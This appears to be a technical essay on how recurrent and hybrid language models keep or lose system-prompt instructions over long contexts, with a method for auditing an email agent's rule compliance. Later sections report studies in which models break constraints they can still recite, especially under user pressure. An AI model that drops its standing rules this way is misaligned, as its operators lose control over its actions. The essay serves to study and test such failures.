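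Gate values in real models vary from token to token. Qwen-style models compute α = exp(−λδ), where λ is a decay rate that each head learns in training and δ is a positive step that the head computes from the current token. Mia and Amini suggest thinking of δ as the head's clock. Each head's half-life is constant in clock time, but the number of tokens it spans depends on the text. Two heads with the same λ can therefore keep a write for very different numbers of tokens.

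The model's weights give only a rough estimate of how long a stored instruction will last. *DASC* (2026), a study of how to compress saved states, estimated from the weights alone how long each head's memory should last and compared this with the decay on real prompts. The median correlation was 0.80 for Qwen3-Next, 0.86 for Kimi-Linear and 0.90 for Kimi K3. That is good enough to sort the heads from fast to slow, but not to determine whether a particular head keeps a rule for 5,000 tokens or for 20,000.

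The choice of average matters even with logged gates. Suppose a head's gate is 0.9999 on almost every token but drops to 0.01 on one token in a thousand, perhaps at a document boundary. The median gate gives a half-life of 6,900 tokens. The mean of the gates' logarithms gives 147, because each drop wipes out 99% of the state. Multiplying the gates together avoids the problem.

### Erasure by later keys

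How much of an old write the delta rule removes depends on where the later keys point.

If the keys point in random directions in d dimensions, kkᵀ averages to I/d, and each token multiplies the expected readout by 1 − β/d. With β = 0.5 and d = 128, that factor is 0.9961, so without a gate the expected readout halves in about 177 tokens. With β = 1, it halves in 88. Adding a gate of 0.999 to the β = 0.5 case shortens the half-life to 141 tokens.

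Erasure also turns x away from its original direction. After those 177 tokens, x typically has 59% of its original length, but its component along the original key has shrunk to 50%. The rest of x lies along other directions, so the head also returns a little of the old value in response to unrelated queries.

If no later token writes along a stored instruction's key, k·x is zero at every step and none of the instruction is overwritten. At the other extreme, in an example from Mia and Amini, a head writes to the same key at every token. With β = 0.5, a single token erases half of an earlier write, and the gate has little effect.

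Repetitive text falls in between. Suppose the agent reads forty supplier emails built on one template, and a head gives them all the same key, which has an overlap of 0.3 with the rule's key. The first email removes some of the part of x along that direction, and the later ones remove what is left of it. The total loss can't exceed 0.3², or 9%, however many emails arrive. Varied text does more damage because its keys eventually cover every direction. Under plain addition, repetitive text does more damage than varied text, because each similar key adds more crosstalk.

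A stored instruction lasts longer if it lies in directions that later text leaves free. If the keys of later text spread over only 64 of the 128 dimensions, a write inside those 64 loses half its strength in 88 tokens at β = 0.5, while a write outside them is not erased. It is plausible that later keys leave this many dimensions unused, since Nazari and Rusch could delete about half of the key channels in many pretrained models with a modest loss of performance.

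In *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention*, Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026) propose an update rule that would make erasure much slower. They object that the delta rule disturbs every value stored at an overlapping key. Their rule corrects the state only along the direction vkᵀ, so the disturbance is proportional to the overlap between the keys times the overlap between the values. For random directions, the average fraction retained per token rises from 1 − β/d to 1 − β/d². At β = 0.5 and d = 128, with no gate, the half-life rises from 177 tokens to about 22,700. Auditors of such a model would have to log the values as well as the keys.

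### Which instructions should last

The first testable prediction from these formulas is that the same rule lasts for very different lengths of time in different heads, so an auditor can learn little from the average over heads. After a long context, any surviving trace of the original write should be in the few heads with the slowest gates.

The later text's subject should also affect how much of the instruction survives, but how it does so depends on the layer type. In a Mamba-2 layer, the subject matters only through the gates, so two texts that produce the same gates cause the same loss. In a delta-rule layer, a text whose keys resemble the instruction's keys should erase more of the instruction than an equally long text whose keys don't. An auditor could test this by comparing 10,000 tokens about email permissions with 10,000 tokens about soil chemistry. Because subject matter may not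 predict key overlap, the auditor would also need to check the logged keys to confirm that the two texts differ as intended.

In a head with pure decay and one gate, everything written at the same time fades in proportion. Under the delta rule, however, later text can overwrite part of an instruction and leave the rest intact. If it overwrites what is stored under the keys for "unless the address belongs to the auditor" but not the main clause, the agent would apply the instruction without its exception. A short test question about the main clause may therefore miss the loss of other parts, such as a list of approved addresses.

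In any head with pure decay, a late reminder should outlast the original instruction because it has passed through fewer gates. Under the delta rule this is likely but not certain, since an old write in a direction that later writes don't touch can survive better than a recent one in a direction they often overwrite.

A write with a small survival factor can still affect the output, because Qwen-style models rescale each head's readout to a standard size before using it. The write's influence therefore depends on its size relative to the rest of the readout. In a head with a constant gate of 0.999 and equally strong writes, the newest token accounts for 0.1% of the total weight and a token 690 positions back for 0.05%. If the head writes little after storing a rule, the rule can dominate the readout even after shrinking a hundredfold.

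### Gates in current models

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashQLA*, measured decay in two Qwen3.8 models on texts of 32,000 tokens. For each head, they counted how many tokens the gates took to shrink a write to e⁻¹⁰ of its original size, about one part in 22,000. The count was below 8,000 tokens for 66.9% of the heads in the 27-billion-parameter model and 80.7% in the 2.4-trillion-parameter one. If decay is steady, writes in those heads have a half-life of less than about 570 tokens.

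Lin and colleagues use this to speed up processing. When their software splits a long text into parts, it starts each fast head from an empty state a limited distance back instead of passing it the full history. They report that the numerical error remains small. So for most heads in these models, a system prompt at the start of a long session has no direct effect on the state by the end. Erasure doesn't change this conclusion, because it can only remove more.

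An audit can therefore focus on the remaining third or fifth of the heads. It still needs gate values from the actual session, because although each head kept a characteristic pattern of decay across 24 texts, the exact distances varied with the input.

Memory stored across several heads can also fade more gradually than memory in any one of them. *DAMI* (2026) notes that a head with roughly constant decay has a single exponential timescale. A sum of fast and slow exponentials drops steeply at first and then levels off, so an auditor who extrapolates from the loss over the first 1,000 tokens will underestimate what remains after 100,000.

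### Models that forget too little

A high survival factor doesn't guarantee good recall. *Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied Mamba-2 models trained on texts of 8,000 tokens. Of the eight heads it plotted from one layer, three still kept more than 99.7% of the first token's write after 8,000 tokens. At that rate, the half-life is about 1.9 million tokens. Yet while most of the models could find a five-digit passkey almost perfectly in texts of up to 8,000 tokens, they did poorly or failed completely beyond 16,000, even when the passkey was close to the end.

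Very slow decay can ruin recent memories through crosstalk. Suppose a head with d = 128 and random keys has made 200,000 equally strong writes without any decay. When it reads back something written 100 tokens ago, the right value scores 1 and a typical wrong one about 3.5. With a gate of 0.995, the right value scores 0.61 and a typical wrong one only 0.08, but nothing remains of a rule from the start of the context. A single head with one constant gate can't both keep early rules and recall recent tokens reliably, so the model needs separate heads for the two or very selective writes.

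Chen and colleagues confirmed the diagnosis by making the models forget more without retraining them. In one test, they multiplied every gate by 0.9999 and every write by 0.75. In another, they subtracted the decayed contribution of old text from the state, leaving exactly the state that a sliding window over recent text would produce. Both changes reduced the breakdown, but the first also worsened predictions on short texts.

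"Stuffed Mamba" traces recurrent models' failure to forget to training texts that were too short to fill the state. A 370-million-parameter model trained on 512-token texts could forget old content early in training but gradually lost that ability. Models learned to forget only when the training length exceeded a minimum that grew linearly with state size. Learning to forget didn't prevent long recall. After further training on longer texts, the 370-million-parameter model found passkeys almost perfectly at 256,000 tokens. However, the filler in that task is repetitive, so it puts far less new information into the state than an agent's tool output would.

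More recent results don't all favor faster forgetting. *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant of Mamba-2 that suppresses decay. Its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), averaged over several context lengths, was 13.0, compared with 6,606 for the unmodified model. Mamba-2 uses the same step size for decay and for writing, so a smaller step also weakens new writes, and this may have helped relieve the overload. The variant predicted text much better, but its use of the context improved little. On LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, it scored 9.6 and the unmodified model 7.1. LongMamba, which filters what enters the slow channels, scored 13.7, though its perplexity was slightly worse than the variant's.

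Mia and Amini multiplied the decay rate λ in every recurrent head of three hybrid Qwen3.5 models by the same factor. Halving the rates, which makes the heads forget more slowly, lengthened the models' reasoning on 200 mathematics problems by 32% to 55%. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 25.0%, and the number of its responses stuck in loops rose from 13 to 87. Doubling the rates shortened reasoning by 12% to 23% with no detected loss of accuracy. Slowing decay is therefore a risky way to keep instructions from fading, at least when it is applied to all heads after training. Since all the tasks were mathematical, it is still unknown whether doubling the rates makes a model lose its system prompt sooner. This would be easy to test, because the edit changes one stored number per head.

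### Reserved channels and slower decay laws

If one gate can't preserve both old and recent text, a designer can reserve part of the state for each. Das and Zhu, in *Understanding and Fixing Bottlenecks in State Space Models*, describe the problem as a collapse of the learned decay values into a narrow range, which leaves a model with too few timescales. Their fix, called polarization, sets one dimension to never decay and another to keep only the latest input, while the rest stay trainable. Mamba models with this change did substantially better at associative recall over long contexts. In the non-decaying dimension R is always 1, so only crosstalk can degrade an old write. That dimension can't clear itself, so the overload that Chen and colleagues found could presumably build up there.

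Some trained layers have a wide range of half-lives. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained layers to copy 4,096 random tokens. In Kimi Delta Attention, about 44% of the key channels had a half-life below one token, almost all the others kept at least 95.8% of their content over the whole text, and fewer than 0.4% fell in between. When the researchers set all the gates to exactly 1 without retraining, accuracy dropped from 48.5% to 0.4%, so the layer had come to depend on the fast channels discarding their content. In Gated DeltaNet, which has one gate per head, the half-lives exceeded a billion tokens, and the same change made no difference. The architecture therefore allows almost perfect retention, and fast decay in ordinary text is a result of training.

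Decay is also not always a simple exponential. Dadwal proves in *The Illusion of State* that in a linear state-space model, memory after k steps can follow k^(m−1)ρᵏ instead of ρᵏ. Here ρ is the size of the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that updates the state, and m is the size of its dominant Jordan block, a group of dimensions that feed into one another and that no change of coordinates can separate. The smallest example is the matrix with rows (ρ, 1) and (0, ρ). Its k-th power contains the entry kρᵏ⁻¹, which for ρ = 0.999 grows for about 1,000 steps before shrinking. In Dadwal's experiments, such matrices improved associative recall but made models worse at formal counting tasks.

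This law gives no reason to expect an old instruction to last longer in Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet or Kimi Delta Attention. Their gates lie below 1 and their erasure step never lengthens x, so a write can't grow after the layer makes it. An auditor needs Dadwal's correction only for designs whose state dimensions feed into one another as in the example matrix.

### First and last items

Decay and erasure should both favor recent text, which copying experiments can test. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's smaller delta-rule layers, the last 16 tokens had a 1.41-fold advantage over the first 16, which fits this prediction. For plain linear attention and a version with a separate decay gate per channel, the ratio was 0.88, so the first 16 tokens had the advantage. The models did not write to, decay or erase their memory while reproducing the text, so the difference must have arisen while they were reading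 it.

The larger copying layers help separate the two causes. Gated DeltaNet copied the first eighth of the text with 85.3% accuracy and the last eighth with 90.6%, even though its gates caused almost no decay. DeltaNet, which has no gates, scored 87.6% on the first eighth and 92.9% on the last. This is good evidence that the delta rule by itself favors recent text, as the survival factor predicts. The formula does not explain why plain linear attention, where every write has a survival factor of 1, copies early tokens slightly better.

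With random keys and a write strength (β) of 0.5, only about one ten-millionth of the first write would survive 4,096 tokens. Yet these layers copied most of the early tokens correctly, so they must have avoided those conditions. They could have used a lower write strength, since a value of about 0.02 would raise the half-life to some 4,000 tokens. The heads could also have divided the tokens among themselves, or spread the keys so that they rarely overlapped. The half-life of 177 tokens therefore shows how fast erasure can be, but it is a poor forecast for a trained layer whose write strengths and keys nobody has logged.

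Language models trained on ordinary text often retain the beginning of their input well too. Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of 8 to 128 short statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and asked about one of them. Accuracy was highest for statements near the start and the end. Random tokens between the list and the question lowered accuracy at every position, most of all near the end of the list.

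To find out where the early statements were stored, they multiplied each channel's gates over the whole list to get the gate share R. They selected the channels in which more than 70% of the entries kept at least 0.7 of their content, and these were concentrated in a few layers. In the three layers with the most selected channels, setting the gates of those channels to zero at the first statement sharply reduced recall of that statement. Doing the same to equally many random channels had little effect. This is the most direct evidence that gate products can locate the channels that early recall depends on.

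However, gate products can't explain why the first statement is recalled better than one in the middle. Within a channel, the earlier write always has the smaller gate share, so decay alone would make accuracy rise steadily towards the end. Something else must favor the start, such as stronger writes or a nearly empty state. Airlangga and colleagues have some evidence for the effect of a nearly empty state. When they filled one layer's state with random numbers before the list began, recall of the middle statements improved and the curve became flatter.

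Early text can also have an advantage in models without recurrent memory. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) repeated one token at intervals among random tokens and measured how strongly seven models predicted each of the tokens that had followed it. They averaged over 5,000 random prompts so that the meaning of particular words couldn't affect the result. Falcon-Mamba, a recurrent model, favored early positions and Mistral, an attention model, favored late ones, but the two kinds of architecture didn't differ consistently. In a second test, with five short sequences spread over about 1,000 tokens, retrieval was weakest for those in the middle.

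A system prompt may benefit from being first, but these experiments can't show that the benefit lasts through an agent's session. They used contexts hundreds of times shorter than 200,000 tokens and tested recall of names and random tokens, not obedience to a rule.

### One head and the whole network

Apart from rounding, the survival factor is exact for one head if the gates, write strengths and keys come from the run in question. It measures only what remains of the original write, and a network with many layers may have made other copies of the instruction since then.

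While the agent is reading an invoice, a head in layer 5 may return part of the email rule. That output changes the current token's vector, which layer 6 uses to compute its own keys, values and gates. Layer 6 can then write some of the rule into its state again, thousands of tokens after the system prompt. If the agent notes in its reasoning that it must ask before sending email, every recurrent layer writes that note into its state. An attention layer can also retrieve the rule from its cache and pass it to later recurrent layers. By the end of the context, the original write may have a survival factor of almost zero while newer copies are still strong.

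The same dependence limits predictions about changes to the model. Mia and Amini's results on decay rates hold exactly within a layer whose inputs stay fixed. When every layer is edited, only the first recurrent layer still receives the same inputs, and only if the model reads the same text. The inputs to deeper layers change, so Mia and Amini had to measure the effect on reasoning.

An auditor can measure how much rewriting occurs by running a context with and without the rule and subtracting one head's state from the other. If later tokens produced the same keys, values and gates in both runs, the difference would be only the rule's original writes, each reduced as the formula predicts. This should be almost exactly true of a recurrent first layer, except for the few tokens after the rule that the layer's short convolution mixes with it. In deeper layers, any departure from the prediction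 comes from later tokens that the layer processed differently because of the rule. That departure may include a renewed copy of the instruction, but it may also include side effects, such as a change in tone, that would not help stop the email.

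## Checking whether the model wrote the instruction to memory at all

The survival factor is the fraction of the original write that remains, so it can be high even when the memory holds very little of the instruction. A head that stores a token at a write strength of 0.01 and keeps 90% of it ends up with a tenth as much as a head that stores it at 0.9 and keeps 10%. An auditor therefore also has to check how strongly the model wrote the instruction. Even a state with spare capacity may not store it, because the gates control what enters the state, and training determines what the gates respond to.

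### Where the gate values come from

Gated DeltaNet computes its write strength and decay gate from the current token's vector alone. The same vector therefore produces the same gates whatever the layer has already stored, as Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SDG*. The delta rule reads the state to compute its correction, but the gates don't depend on the result.

An earlier instruction can therefore change how strongly a layer writes a later token only if lower layers have already mixed the instruction into that token's vector. The first layer has no layers below it, so it gives the word "invoice" the same gates whether or not the system prompt mentions invoices.

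Deng and colleagues propose a partial remedy. After every 64 tokens, their layer compares the state with its value 64 tokens earlier and uses the difference to compute an extra decay factor for each entry. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, this improved text prediction and average retrieval for all four recurrent designs they tried, though results on reasoning and other long-context tasks were mixed. The extra factor can only shrink entries, so it can't strengthen a token that the layer wrote too weakly.

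Mamba-2 uses one gate, Δ, for both writing and forgetting. Each head multiplies the new write by Δ and the old state by exp(−aΔ), where a is a positive number the head learns. With a = 1, a gate of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state and scales the new write by 0.1, while a gate of 2 keeps 14% and scales the write by 2. Unless a is very small, a head can't store one instruction strongly without erasing much of what it stored before, including other instructions.

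### A phonebook with the question first

Most recall tests put the question last, so the model has to store everything it might be asked about. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) puts the question first. The prompt starts with an instruction to memorise a named person's phone number, followed by a phonebook and then a request for the number. The model needs to keep only ten digits, so a small state should not be an obstacle.

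They tested two pure Mamba-2 models, NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter model and Mistral's 7.3-billion-parameter Codestral Mamba. Each layer in both models has a state of about a million numbers. By the S/36 rule, a layer that size could learn to recall about 29,000 pairs, and a 150-entry phonebook contains only 1,500 digits. Accuracy still fell steadily as the phonebook grew.

Yarden and colleagues then put the word "target" in front of the right entry. This added at most two tokens to the prompt but more than doubled the NVIDIA model's accuracy on long phonebooks, and Codestral Mamba improved too. Since the phonebook and the state size were the same, the models must have processed the marked entry differently.

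Part of the difference was in the state itself. To test this, the researchers replaced the phone numbers with professions and trained classifiers to recover the right person's profession from each layer's state. When the entry was marked, the classifiers did better and succeeded from earlier layers on. The models had therefore stored the unmarked entry less well, so a fault in the final readout alone couldn't explain the difference. The gap between the gates' values for the target's digits and for other people's digits was also wider when the entry was marked.

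The strongest evidence comes from swapping gate values between runs. Yarden and colleagues recorded Δ for the target's ten digits in the marked run and used those values in the unmarked run, without changing the prompt. Accuracy rose almost to the marked level. The reverse swap lowered accuracy on the marked prompt to the unmarked level. When they instead multiplied the ten unmarked gates by a constant, a large constant made accuracy nearly perfect, and a constant below 1 could bring it close to zero. Changing the gates on ten tokens was therefore enough to raise or lower accuracy. Because Δ also controls forgetting, we can't tell from the swap how much of the gain came from a stronger write and how much from clearing older content.

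To find out why the gates were wrong even though the question had already named the person, Yarden and colleagues trained a classifier on each layer's token vectors to tell the target's last digit from the last digits of other entries. This worked within one or two layers with the marker, but without it the classifier's performance took nearly ten layers to level off. The gates were even later. Their values began to separate target from non-target at about the layer where the vectors first did, but took roughly ten more layers to do so well.

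To see which layers mattered, the researchers swapped the gates in the first layer, then in the first two, and so on. The gains came from the early and middle layers. In the earlier part of that range, the token vectors already encoded that this entry was the right one, but the gates did not yet reflect it. Swapping the whole token vector also changes what the layer writes and how it reads, yet it produced much the same gains as swapping the gates alone, so the gates are the most likely fault.

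Yarden and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Ordinary training may mostly reward the use of nearby text, or a gate that depends on a single token's vector may be too limited. Their experiments don't distinguish between them.

### A rule stated first and needed later

In the phonebook prompt, the question acts as a standing rule, since it comes first and determines what matters in the text that follows. Suppose the email agent's system prompt also includes a rule to report any change in a supplier's bank details, and an invoice thousands of tokens later contains a new account number. If the agent runs on a model like these two, its early layers write that number about as strongly as any other number, because the rule has not yet affected their gates. The agent may then fail to report the change even though its state still holds the rule.

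Something like this must have happened in the phonebook test, because deeper layers distinguished the right entry from the others. They couldn't have done so if the models had lost the name to look up. A probe that finds the rule in the state can't detect this kind of failure, because the state lacks the later fact to which the rule applies.

Storing the rule itself is a different problem. When the model reads "ask before emailing anyone outside the company", its gates can depend on the rule's wording and its place in the system prompt, if training has linked those features to strong writes, but not on whether such an email will come up later. In that case, those features might work like the word "target", and the model would store a clearly worded rule better than an unmarked phonebook entry, though the phonebook experiments don't test this.

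Gates can learn to respond to earlier context, at least in small models. In *Dynamic Compression in Recurrent Networks*, Pari, Bahlous-Boldi and Agrawal (2026) trained four-layer Gated DeltaNet models on sequences of vectors that defined three functions. A few examples then showed which function the model would need. One group of models read the whole context again after those examples, and on this second pass the last layer's write strengths varied systematically with the function in question. The average error of these models was 0.0014, compared with a median of 0.017 for models that read the context once.

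The delay may also affect hybrid models less. With one attention layer for every three recurrent ones, spread evenly, attention could bring an early rule into a token's vector by about the fourth layer, well before the tenth. The gates might still lag behind.

### Recall that ordinary training does not teach

The phonebook results come from two models and one artificial task. Training experiments support the broader point that a model can fail to store text even when it has plenty of room for it.

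Lindqvist and Orvieto gave language models of about 340 million parameters the same passage twice in a row and measured how often the models correctly predicted the next token of the second copy. With a passage of 2,048 tokens, a softmax attention model was right 95.4% of the time and a DeltaNet model 56%. At 4,096 tokens, the first copy hardly helped DeltaNet, which scored close to the 50% it reached without having read the passage before. Yet a single layer of this size can learn to recall thousands of random pairs, and the DeltaNet model has twenty layers.

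Training the same model directly on copying raised its accuracy at 4,096 tokens to 99.8% with no change in state size, and after further training on longer passages it reached 98% at 16,384 tokens. The training also reduced the model's next-token accuracy on text it had not already read, from 49.4% to 22.4%. So the 99.8% shows what the state can hold, but a usable language model may not be able to match it.

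Models gain little from this kind of recall on ordinary text. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's sample, only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare two-token sequence from earlier in the same context. All four of their linear-attention models were clearly worse than softmax attention on those tokens and nearly equal to it on the rest.

A change in training gives more direct evidence. During the last fifth of training, some sentences were repeated later in the same context, and extra weight was given to tokens that the model predicted better with a long context than with a short one. The state size and the number of training tokens stayed the same. Averaged over the four architectures, accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by 18.5 percentage points and question answering improved by 5.2 points, but the models predicted ordinary text somewhat worse.

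Much larger models have the same weakness. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained linear-attention models and Transformers with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens or more. The models were then given five sentences, each stating a person's year of birth, with unrelated Wikipedia text mixed in, and had to answer with the first person's year. Without the extra text, every model scored at least 99%. With 2,000 tokens of it, the best 8-billion-parameter linear model scored 68.2%, while both Transformers of that size stayed above 97%. With 4,000 tokens, the best linear model scored 50.2%.

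Each layer of these 8-billion-parameter linear models stores its state in about a million numbers, far more than five names and years require. Allen-Zhu concludes that the limit is probably one of learning, and that much longer training might remove it. The delta rule gave no consistent advantage. This test is closer to a system-prompt rule than the phonebook test is, because the model has to keep a plain sentence before there is any sign that it will matter. Later text could also have erased the sentence, so a weak write is only one possible cause.

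The same linear models did almost perfectly on a popular test that hides a sentence about a "special magic number" in a long text. Two of the 8-billion-parameter models scored 100% on its easiest version at 8,000 tokens. Allen-Zhu attributes this to the odd sentence, which stands out from the surrounding text in a way that a birth year does not. An auditor who tests an agent's memory with a bizarre rule will probably overestimate how well the agent retains ordinary rules.

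### Which words the state loses

A model may store the gist of a rule but lose particular words. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in which tokens Mamba models lose. They ran texts of 4 to 256 tokens through frozen pretrained models, trained a second Mamba model to reconstruct each text from the final state alone, and counted the tokens missing from each reconstruction.

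The reconstructions omitted numbers most often. At 256 tokens, the smallest model, with 130 million parameters, omitted 50.8% of the numbers in news text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters omitted 22.7%. Among names, the models omitted those of organisations most often, at 35.8% and 12.3% respectively. When a reconstruction got a number wrong, most of the number's characters were usually wrong. Reconstructions were also much worse for mathematical text than for web text, and worse for tweets in African American Vernacular English than for the same tweets in Standard American English.

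Rarity in the training data probably explains part of this. On average, in a sample of that data, each distinct number appeared 14 times, while each determiner, such as "the", appeared about 16,000 times. The model also lost more tokens from texts that it predicted less well.

For the email agent, this suggests that "ask before sending" is more likely to be written to memory than the details around it. A rule such as "ask before approving payments above 5,000 euros to Northwind" depends on a number and a company name. Even "above" and "less" were among the fifty tokens that the smallest model's reconstructions omitted most often, at about 11% each. A test of such a rule should therefore include payments just under and just over the limit.

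The omission rates don't apply to current models, because the study tested small models of the original Mamba design on very short texts. Some omissions may also come from the second model, which can fail to write out a word that the state contains. The study doesn't establish whether early or late words are omitted more often, because Hossain and colleagues describe the effect of position one way in their text and the opposite way in a figure caption.

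### Checks on a particular model

The easiest check is to log the gates on the instruction's tokens. A write strength of 0.4 means little without a comparison, such as the same sentence at the same position but inside a quoted email that the agent has no reason to obey. In Gated DeltaNet, it also helps to log the size of the actual change to the state, which is β times the length of (v − αSk), because a high β changes almost nothing if the state already returns the right value for that key.

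The values from the slow heads matter most, since a strong write in a fast head won't preserve a rule that has to last for 200,000 tokens. Averaging can also distort comparisons between layers. Yarden and colleagues found this when they averaged Mamba-2's gates after softplus, the nonlinear function that makes them positive, so they averaged softplus's inputs instead.

Low gate values suggest that the instruction was poorly stored, but they don't prove it, since many weak writes may add up to enough. Changing the gates is a better test, and it is feasible in current hybrid models. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changed β in the Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.5 models, moving it part of the way towards 1 on tokens to be strengthened and multiplying it by a factor below 1 on tokens to be weakened. When a passage supported one answer and the user insisted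 on another, the share of answers that followed the passage rose from 44.0% to 58.2%, and the share that followed the user fell from 22.5% to 5.5%. The method also adjusted the attention layers, so these figures don't show what the gates contributed. An auditor could leave the attention layers unchanged and raise β only on the rule's tokens. If the agent then follows the rule late in the context when it didn't before, the original write was probably too weak.

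Without access to the model's internals, an auditor can run the same long task twice, once with a few words such as "standing rule" in front of the instruction and once without them. If the model complies better with the marker present, the problem may be storage, but the marker may also make the model treat the rule as more important, and in a hybrid model the attention layers read the marker too. Running both versions on a very short context helps, because if the marker improves compliance there as well, it does more than improve storage. With access to the gates, the auditor can copy the gate values on the rule's tokens from the marked run into the unmarked one, as Yarden and colleagues did. If that alone reproduces the improvement, the model complied less without the marker because it wrote the rule to memory too weakly.

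The auditor can also place the instruction before the data, after it, or in both places, because recurrent models are sensitive to order. In *Just read twice* (2024), models' accuracy at finding the elements two lists shared depended on whether the longer or the shorter list came first. If an agent follows a rule placed after the documents but not before them, it can understand and apply the rule, so the problem lies in storing, keeping or retrieving it. Shortening the documents helps to separate these possible causes. If the rule fails after only a few hundred tokens, it has had little time to fade in the slow heads, so a weak write or a poor match between query and key becomes more likely.

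In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) tried all three placements with a question and ten documents, one of which contained the answer. With the question at the end, their state-space model did no better when that document came first than when it was in the middle. With the question at both ends, it did 10.3 percentage points better when the document came first. With the question only at the start, the difference was 2.0 points. A question may help a model store the document right after it, as the word "target" helped with the phonebook entry, and the second copy may then help it retrieve the answer. The test used only 200 questions, and changing the prompt altered several things at once.

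This result also differs from the one for lists of short statements, where Falcon Mamba recalled the first statements especially well. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a rule is well stored just because it comes first.

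## Testing whether instructions and goals still govern behaviour late in a long context

A model can write an instruction to memory strongly, keep it in a few slow heads and still not act on it. To check whether it does, a tester has to let the model read a long context, put it in a situation where the instruction applies, and record what it does. Most published tests like this used transformers, which carry information between tokens through attention alone, or commercial models whose makers don't disclose their layers. The method also applies to recurrent and hybrid models, though some details need changing.

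### One rule and one late decision

For the agent that must ask before emailing anyone outside the company, each run begins with the system prompt, continues with a long transcript of documents and tool results, and ends with a task that requires an email to an outside supplier. A program then checks the log to see whether the agent asked first.

The result means little without three controls. The first leaves the rule out of the system prompt, because some agents ask even without it. The second repeats the rule just before the final task, to show whether the agent can apply it in this situation at all. The third uses a short transcript, to show whether the agent followed the rule to begin with.

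Suppose the agent asks first in 20% of runs without the rule, 95% of runs with the rule repeated at the end, and 50% of runs with the rule only at the start. The early rule then has (50 − 20)/(95 − 20), or 40%, of the effect of a fresh copy.

The transcript should be the same in every condition, and the rule should never come up in it. If the agent writes its own transcript, its replies can reveal the instruction. An agent that has answered in French fifty times can continue in French by imitating its earlier replies, even if its memory keeps nothing of the original instruction. An early violation can likewise make later ones more likely. Some sessions in which the agent writes its own transcript are still worth running, since real agents read their own output.

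### What to vary

Distance is the number of tokens between the rule and the decision, and a test might use distances of 1,000, 10,000, 50,000 and 200,000. The filler text has to come after the rule, because in a recurrent layer only later text can decay or erase it. The filler should also be varied, because repetitive text erases little under a delta-rule update.

Similarity needs its own comparison at a fixed distance, for example between later text about email permissions and later text about soil chemistry.

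An audit could test one, eight and thirty competing instructions. Kruthof (2026) found in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* that the number of constraints in a research brief did not predict how far models strayed from it. However, each brief had only five to eight hard constraints, and the conversations were short.

The final task depends on the type of instruction being tested. A format rule applies to every reply, so any request will test it. Testing a prohibition requires a request that would otherwise lead the agent to do what is prohibited. For a persona, a human or another model usually has to score the reply. Testing a long-term goal requires a decision in which pursuing the goal conflicts with continuing what the agent has been doing.

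Testing four distances, three numbers of instructions, two kinds of later text and four types of instruction in full takes 96 combinations. Choosing one reference condition for each type of instruction and changing one other factor at a time takes only 28. One more combination per type, with every factor at its hardest, can be added in case the factors compound.

### Can the model state the rule, and does it obey?

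These questions need separate branches, so just before the final task the tester copies the model's memory, including the recurrent states and the KV cache, and continues from that copy twice. The tester asks the model which rules apply to outside email in one branch and gives it the task in the other.

Asking both questions in one conversation biases the second answer. *CHARM* (2026), a role-play benchmark, tests whether a model playing a character recognises that the character couldn't know something, and whether it then declines to answer. GPT-4o declined substantially more often when it had first answered the recognition question in the same conversation. It may have been staying consistent with its previous answer.

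Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus, in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*. Each dialogue set one standing constraint and stayed on a related topic without repeating it. At turn 3, 5, 7, 10 or 12, they tested in one branch whether the model followed the constraint while answering a request, and in a separate branch whether it could state the constraint. The models satisfied both the constraint and the request in about 91% of 875 cases. In 88.6% of the failures, the model stated the constraint correctly in the other branch.

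This is good evidence that models break rules they can recite, but not that distance is the reason, since average success was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 47 of the roughly 79 failures, but the share of recited but broken constraints was still 84.4% without it.

In Kruthof's experiment, seven models developed research proposals from a brief over six turns. In one condition the user only asked them to continue, and in another the user repeatedly pressured them, for example by asking for a more novel idea. At the same number of turns, pressure lowered adherence to the brief's constraints by about 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Yet in all 1,423 runs with a complete final recitation, the model restated the brief with at least 80% accuracy.

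The results depended heavily on which model was the judge. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of pressured runs in which a model stretched or broke a constraint it could recite ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. Opus classed most of these cases as stretching a constraint rather than clearly breaking it. A retention test is more reliable with rules that a program can check, such as a rule against sending an email before someone approves it.

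Both studies kept the constraint in the model's context, so an attention layer could read it at any time. A hybrid model's correct recitation of the constraint is therefore weak evidence of what its recurrent state holds. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) found in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* that hybrid models using only the KV cache could name the language an instruction had asked for but did not answer in it.

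### How many runs

If an agent breaks a rule with probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Runs without a violation | Violation rate is below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
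| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One violation in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%. The rate is also per decision, so an agent that breaks the rule in 1% of cases and writes 50 outside emails in a session has about a 39% chance of breaking it at least once.

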